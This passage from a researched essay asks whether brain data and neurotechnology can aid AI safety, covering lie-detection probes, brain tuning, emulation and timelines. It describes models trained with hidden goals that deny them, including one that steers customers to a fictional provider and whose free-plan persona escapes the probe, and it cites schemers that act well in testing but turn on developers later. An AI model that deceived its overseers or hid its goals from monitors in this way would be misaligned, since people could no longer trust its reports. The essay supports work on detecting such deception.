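To illustrate the difference, Emerson imagined a language model that gives false answers to questions it can answer correctly in other contexts. It might be lying in the human sense, by contradicting what it believes and perhaps intending to mislead. Or the context might have led it to adopt a persona that gives false answers, in which case it may have no relevant beliefs or intentions, and the process may have no human counterpart. Under a definition validated in human brains, only the first case would then count as lying, although the model gives people false information in both. The behavioural definition could cover both cases. Emerson was not sure how convincing this was, and asked Cvitkovic why human-derived concepts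 would be essential if the aim was only to prevent the behaviour.

Emerson's objection seems right for deception that people can observe. A developer who finds a model misleading its users should fix it whatever the mechanism. The objection is harder to apply to deception that has not yet shown itself. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, note that a model could appear helpful during testing and act against its developers after deployment. They cite the common argument that a sufficiently capable schemer would be extremely hard to distinguish from an honest model by its behaviour. Behavioural training may also fail in new situations. According to the brain-recording proposal, a model trained only on statements people can verify might still make false ones when they can't.

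The behavioural definition may also rely on some mental concepts, because it refers to an end that the deception serves. Smith and colleagues use a similar definition and conclude that applying it requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. A poker player who bluffs is clearly trying to fool an opponent, because the player would act differently against someone who was likely to see through the bluff.

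This difference matters for safety because developers can often measure and correct a habit with ordinary training, while a strategic deceiver might try to evade the correction. But the test that Smith and colleagues recommend, changing what the model has reason to believe and seeing how its actions change, doesn't require a brain scanner.

### Detecting lies inside models without brain data

Models might deceive people in ways their outputs don't reveal, which is a reason to examine their internals, but researchers can do that without first studying human brains. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model believes to be false. Their criteria for belief don't involve the human brain. They count a model as believing something if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model says it once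 they remove an incentive to say otherwise, or if the model could not have done well in training without learning it.

They trained the probes on 163,016 transcripts whose falsehoods could be identified from the text alone, then tested them on lies that no one could identify from the text. In one test, two models gave the same denial of having a particular hidden goal, which was true for one and false for the other. The probe's AUROC was 0.995. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest statement, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

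Across eight models with hidden goals, five scores were between 0.904 and 0.997, two were just above 0.8, and one was 0.63. The researchers suspect that the model with the lowest score did not believe it had the goal in that context. The score rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model's hidden behaviour. Seven of the eight models came from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), which had found its own probes ineffective on such models.

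Asking a model whether it lied can work about as well as using a probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked the eight models whether they had answered truthfully, then compared the probabilities the models gave to admitting and denying a lie. The median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, found that asking a censored model to classify its own answers worked well, and that probes were a fast alternative that needs little compute.

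A probe can also learn something narrower than lying. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on some kinds of lie and tested them on others. The table compares the results for a simple linear probe on a model with 24 billion parameters with those for a probe trained on the same kind of lie it was tested on.

| Lie in the test | AUROC, probe trained on other lies | AUROC, probe trained on the same kind |
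|---|---|---|
| About the model itself, such as whether it is human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in a harmful context | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

A score of 0.13 means the probe usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies. Cooney and colleagues report mislabelled examples in the harmful-context tests, but random labelling errors would pull scores towards 0.5, not far below it. The probe had probably learned a feature that accompanied lying in its training data and honesty in the test. Hollinsworth and colleagues' better results suggest more varied training data helps, although they used different models and tests.

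One of their experiments is close to Emerson's persona case. They trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. With users on a free plan, it behaved like the original model. The probe flagged 94% of the false denials to business customers and 2% of honest answers. The model also denied having a hidden goal when free users asked, but the probe flagged only 2% of those denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-plan persona might be said to "believe" it has no such goal. The probe would therefore not reveal the goal to an auditor using a free account, but the auditor could discover it by posing as a business customer and asking where to rent computing power. The probe's definition of lying was not based on brain recordings, so Emerson's worry applies to any definition based on belief, whether or not anyone has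 validated it in humans.

### Different mechanisms and the remaining use for brain data

A definition that works in people could still fail in models, because different mechanisms can perform the same function. A binary calculator and a child with a pencil can both add, but someone who defined addition as carrying digits between decimal columns would conclude that the calculator can't. Likewise, if researchers defined lying as inhibiting a truthful response, they might miss lying in a language model that has no truthful response to inhibit.

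The brain-recording proposal answers this objection using the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the algorithm it uses and the physical parts that carry it out. It would define belief and lying at the level of the algorithm, so the definitions could apply to both neurons and computer chips. But brains and models may also use different algorithms. The proposal allows for the possibility that advanced AI may not think like people, and recommends extreme caution in applying human concepts to it in that case. This is sensible advice about which words to use, but such a model could still mislead people, and its developers would need a behavioural definition of deception to address that.

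Few people seem to have pursued the idea. At a Foresight Institute workshop in Berkeley in May 2024, one participant gave a short talk called *Validating / finding alignment-relevant concepts using neural data*. *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) summarises more than a dozen other talks from the event, many of them about emulating brains, but not this one.

Smith and colleagues consider the main bottleneck in this research to be a shortage of examples that researchers can confidently label as strategic deception or honesty. Human recordings might be most useful for addressing this shortage. When a model lies in a fictional scenario, it may only be playing a role, and some prompts seem to change what it believes. People can also play roles, but researchers can give them a real incentive to lie and ask them afterwards what they believed and why they lied. If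 a method for detecting beliefs worked on freely chosen human lies, even when people tried to hide their thoughts, it would have passed a test that is difficult to set up with a model. Developers would still have to test it on each model they wanted to monitor. If the belief signal disappeared whenever people lied, developers would have a specific failure to look for in their own probes.

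## Imitating or emulating the brain, and whether it can be done in time

Developers could also use brain data to build an AI system that works like a human brain. In *Cause Area*, Cvitkovic reasoned that the brain may be the nearest thing to an optimiser that already has human values, so imitating it might produce safer AI. The proposals differ in how much of the brain they would copy.

| Degree of imitation | What it copies | Why it might be safer | What researchers must measure |
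|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning on brain data | Brain activity while people perceive, judge or reason | The model learns how people reach an answer as well as the answer | Many hours of recordings from each of a few people |
| Copying selected algorithms | Particular mechanisms, such as those behind cooperation | Developers can leave out mechanisms they don't want | Circuits, learning rules, and the effects of disturbing them |
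| Partial emulation | Some of one person's judgments | An AI system could consult models of many different people | Enough about each person to predict their judgment of new cases |
| Whole brain emulation | A whole mind | It starts with a person's values | The brain's wiring, the properties of its cells and synapses, and how experience changes them |

### Tuning and selective copying

Researchers can already tune AI models on human brain data. Mineault and colleagues, who evaluated eight ways neuroscience might help AI safety, treat this as a kind of process supervision, which trains a model on the steps towards an answer as well as the answer. They describe an experiment in which researchers tuned three families of speech models on fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. The tuned models relied less on low-level features of sound and did better at tasks involving meaning.

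Better speech recognition is only distantly related to safety. In the most relevant attempt, tuning language models on fMRI recordings of people making moral decisions produced no benefit, possibly because there was too little data. Mineault and colleagues concluded in 2024 that nobody had clearly demonstrated brain tuning in a way directly relevant to safety. None of the newer work described earlier does so either.

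Mineault and colleagues also asked whether brain recordings could compete with ordinary behaviour as a source of data. They took 10 bits per second as the rate to beat, based on an estimate for a wide range of human actions. Two speech decoders that used implanted electrodes had reached 13.3 and 8.7 bits per second. An fMRI text decoder reached 7.0, free spelling with EEG reached 1.3, and functional ultrasound reached 0.09, though from a very small part of the brain. One EEG system reached 16.9, but it detected which flickering symbol a person was looking at.

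These rates are an imperfect guide because they mostly measure how fast someone can send a deliberate message. Alignment researchers would also want information that the person isn't trying to send, such as doubt about a moral judgment. A slow signal that carried this information could be more valuable to them than a fast spelling device. Mineault and colleagues recommend recording a small number of people for at least tens of hours each. One project has already scanned people while they watched six seasons of the television series *Friends*, which took about 50 hours.

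Copying selected algorithms requires more understanding. Cvitkovic suggested that different circuits might control exploration and self-preservation, in which case developers could build a system that explores without copying the drive to survive. Mineault and colleagues also favour selective copying, because people wage war, favour their own group and fall for manipulation. They would copy robust perception, cooperation and the ability to understand other minds. But understanding what other people believe can help a person deceive them as well as cooperate with them.

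### A parliament of partial emulations

Cvitkovic's "moral parliament" would be made up of partial brain emulations, because real people would be too slow for an advanced AI system to consult. He thought it conceivable that each emulation's errors would be much smaller than the differences between people.

The idea depends heavily on that condition. Suppose people rate how wrong an action is from 0 to 100, and their ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. A model that assigned everyone the average rating would have a typical error of 20 points. Personal models with a typical error of 10 would preserve much of the real disagreement. Models with a typical error of 25 would be less accurate than the average, and most of the parliament's disagreements would be noise.

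A larger parliament of models reduces independent errors in the average, but not a bias the models share. If 100 models each have a typical error of 10 points and their errors are independent, their average will typically be off by about 1 point. If they also share a bias of 5 points, the average will have that bias too. A shared bias is likely if one developer builds all the models from the same language model.

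The members also may not need brain data. Mineault and colleagues describe a language model, tuned on results from 160 psychology tasks, that could predict people's behaviour in many of them. Cvitkovic wanted forecasters to estimate when brain imaging would predict a person's yes-or-no moral judgments in advance with over 90% accuracy. Such accuracy would support his case only if a model trained on the same person's earlier answers did worse.

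Brain data might help most with unfamiliar questions. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary is asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention. The model would probably invent one, while a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. A member of the parliament trained only on past judgments could likewise invent a plausible opinion about a case that the person it imitates had never considered. An advanced AI system would probably raise many such cases.

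### Is an emulation aligned by definition?

Cvitkovic wrote that a whole brain emulation "is aligned with at least one human's values by definition". He was describing perfect mimicry, which a real emulation would fall short of. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as something researchers have to measure separately, even when a model qualifies as an emulation. An emulation that agreed with its original on 99.9% of decisions would still have a 63% chance of disagreeing at least once in 1,000 decisions, if its errors were independent. Errors might also be more common in situations the original had never faced.

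A perfect copy could change too, because its experiences after copying would differ from its original's. Mineault and colleagues point out that even genetically identical twins can lead very different lives. An emulation might run much faster than a person, exist in many copies, alter its own code or hold far more power than its original did. The original's good behaviour would be weak evidence of how the emulation would act in those conditions. Developers could prevent some of this change by stopping the emulation from learning, but that would make it much less useful.

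It also matters whom we copy, because an emulation of a cruel person would have that person's values. Choosing someone admirable helps, but Mineault and colleagues note that even a choice like Gandhi raises hard questions about identity and values. People also often act against their own values. A faithful emulation of someone who values honesty but lies under pressure would probably lie under pressure too. So the claim isn't strictly true even of a perfect copy, which would have the person's values but might not act on them.

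It is easier to defend the weaker claim that an emulated mind, if it failed, might fail in familiar ways. People have long experience of judging, negotiating with and restraining other people, and Mineault and colleagues argue that some of this experience would carry over to an emulated mind. That familiarity would be an advantage over an AI system whose mistakes nobody could anticipate.

### How far emulation has come

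Emulation begins with a connectome, a map of a nervous system's neurons and the connections between them. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices far thinner than a hair, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and use software to trace each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes.

Researchers have completed this work for fruit flies. Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* covers the whole brain and nerve cord of one male fly, about 166,700 neurons. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems demonstrated a simulation of 139,255 fly neurons connected to a simulated body. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the simulated fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae, but it can't form memories because the model has no rules for changing its connections. A human emulation with the same limitation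 could not learn or revise an opinion.

Emulating a mammal's brain is much further off. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest detailed map of mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human sample is about the same size, less than a millionth of a human brain, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

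Mineault and colleagues estimated what a human connectome would require with current electron microscopes. Four of the fastest machines, working together, could in theory image a cubic millimetre in five weeks. A human brain contains about 1.3 million cubic millimetres, so finishing in ten years would take about 50,000 machines. They put the total cost at $20 trillion to $59 trillion, extrapolating from an earlier estimate for the mouse. Most of the money in such budgets goes to human checking, which accounted for over 97% of the mouse estimate.

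A newer method might be far cheaper. Researchers would give each neuron a molecular barcode, expand the tissue and read the barcodes with light microscopes, so that software could match the pieces of a neuron with less human help. Mineault and colleagues think this could make a human connectome feasible in under ten years and for under $1 billion. That estimate depends on several advances that nobody has combined at this scale.

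Even a complete map would leave out much of what an emulation needs. It would show which neurons connect, but often not how strongly they affect each other, how the connections change with learning, or how chemicals such as hormones alter the whole network. Researchers could measure some of this in living brains, but Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron detail. They expect recording to lag behind mapping for the foreseeable future, so researchers would have to use small animals to learn how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure.

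A less detailed alternative is to train a model to predict brain activity without reproducing every cell. Stanford announced such an effort in late 2026 and plans to collect data for five years, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether the project is feasible and how useful it would be.

### The limits of implanted electrodes

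Electrodes can't supply the missing recordings because they destroy too many neurons for each one they record, a ratio introduced earlier as the butcher number. The estimate of about 200 for the Utah array is more reliable than the estimate of 2.5 for Neuropixels.

Kaszás, Meszéna and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the Electrical Activity of all Cortical Neurons*, estimated butcher numbers (neurons damaged per neuron recorded) from the volume of tissue that each device damages. One 96-electrode array in a human patient damaged about 0.92 cubic millimetres of tissue, which would contain about 23,000 neurons. It recorded 80 neurons, which gives a butcher number of 288. Across four human studies of such arrays, the butcher number ranged from 188 to 290. In two human studies with slimmer, Neuropixels-type probes, it was 6.5 and 8.7. These figures count only the damage from insertion, and scarring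 can kill more neurons later.

If a device destroys b neurons for each one it records, it can record at most 1/(1 + b) of a brain. That is about 0.3% when b is 288 and 13% when b is 6.5. Kaszás and colleagues suggest aiming for a b below 0.05, which would allow about 95%.

The butcher number matters much less for the more modest proposals. Recording 5,000 neurons involved in valuation with a butcher number of 6.5 would destroy about 32,500 of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons. The larger obstacle is persuading a healthy person to have brain surgery.

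Brain-computer interfaces have helped patients speak, walk and use computers, and several companies are testing implants in clinical trials. But Kaszás and colleagues found that even the most advanced human recordings captured only hundreds of neurons at a time. Better software has partly made up for this limit. According to MIT, AI is partly responsible for a growing share of the advances in neurotechnology over the past decade.

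The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has doubled about every 7.4 years. Musacchio (2026), in *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, finds that the trend has held and that optical methods have grown even faster. A commenter on *Distillation of neurotech and alignment workshop* used the 7.4-year figure and a starting point of 10,000 neurons in 2023 to predict recordings of every neuron in a human brain by 2104, but the arithmetic is wrong. Reaching 100 billion neurons from 10,000 takes about 23 doublings, or 172 years, which gives a date near 2195.

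### The timetable

In 2022, Cvitkovic thought that with concerted effort, neurotechnologies then in development could meaningfully help AI safety in 10 to 20 years, or between 2032 and 2042. He expected neurotechnologies then in clinical trials to have large-scale effects in 10 to 50 years, with a mean of 30 years, or about 2052.

He based these forecasts on past inventions. Deep brain stimulation took about 40 years to go from its first human demonstration to regular use, partly because American regulators halted sales for about two decades. Cochlear implants took about 50 years. He found that neurotechnologies tended to take 10 to 20 years to go from preclinical development to a successful human demonstration, and that widespread adoption within ten years of a demonstration would be unprecedented.

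The earlier range also depends on a concerted effort, which had barely started. Cvitkovic could identify only one organisation, Neuralink, whose stated aims fitted differential neurotechnology development. If a concerted effort began at the end of 2026, the same estimate would give a range of roughly 2036 to 2046.

AI has advanced much faster. OpenAI released ChatGPT only a few months after Cvitkovic's post, and language models have since gone from answering questions to carrying out long programming tasks on their own. *Distillation of neurotech and alignment workshop* reports that participants had already warned that the most useful neurotechnologies might not be ready before AI matched people's general abilities. A technology that starts to help in the late 2030s could easily arrive after the most important decisions about advanced AI have been made.

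Cvitkovic answered concerns about slow adoption by pointing out that BCIs don't need many users to matter for AI safety. A few volunteers could supply useful data, and if developers trained an AI system to imitate one person's values, better access to that person's moral judgments could make a large difference. This is a good answer to the 30-year forecast, which is about widespread use, but it doesn't shorten the 10-to-20-year estimate, because Cvitkovic had already assumed a few users would be enough when making it.

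The same concern about time led AE Studio, a software company, to shift its focus from BCIs to direct work on alignment in 2023, because it had come to expect advanced AI sooner. Cvitkovic had named the company in *Cause Area* as a possible recipient of funding for open-source neurotechnology software.

AI could also speed up neurotechnology. Mapping would benefit most, because much of its cost is human checking that software could take over. Surgery, recruiting volunteers and following their health for years are harder to speed up. But an AI system that could transform neuroscience might already be powerful enough to need aligning. In that case, emulation could help with later systems, but developers would need another way to make the first ones safe.

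Of the proposals, tuning depends least on building new instruments and best fits a short timetable, because researchers can start with existing scanners.

### Could the same research make AI more dangerous?

Brain research might also bring dangerous AI closer. Cvitkovic acknowledged in 2022 that deep learning drew partly on models of neurons, and that nobody could be sure in advance whether new insights would favour safer systems. *How might neurotechnology impact AI safety for good or for ill?* (Bain, McCay and Singh, 2026) discusses a related idea, the "neural democratisation of AI", which Bain and McCay introduced in 2024. Better neurotechnology would produce more data and better models of the brain, which AI researchers could use, so more groups might become able to build powerful AI.

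Critics of emulation research argue that researchers would learn to reproduce parts of the brain, including some that make people intelligent, before they could emulate all of it. AI companies could use those parts long before anyone had a copy with human values. The research would therefore be harmful until it almost completely succeeded, and it might never get that far.

Machine learning could make the problem worse if researchers trained neural networks to stand in for parts of the brain they didn't understand. The result might behave like a person for half a minute but become less human over days, as its artificial parts learned in ways no human does. Researchers would then have a capable system without the main reason for trusting it.

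Brain-inspired AI has attracted commercial interest. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) describes a company that hopes to use ideas from the brain to build models that need far less power than large language models. Cheaper AI would be useful to many people, including those who take little care over safety. But AI has advanced quickly without much recent help from neuroscience, so further insights might make less difference than the critics fear.

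The risk also varies with the kind of research. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align brain-like AI, argued in 2023 that connectomics looks very good in terms of AI risk. One reason to treat it differently is that researchers can map a brain's wiring without working out how it learns, and the learning algorithm is probably what AI companies would most want to copy. But an emulation would soon need that algorithm too. Although the simulated fly shows how much behaviour a map can support without it, a human emulation that could never learn would be of little help in making other AI systems safe.
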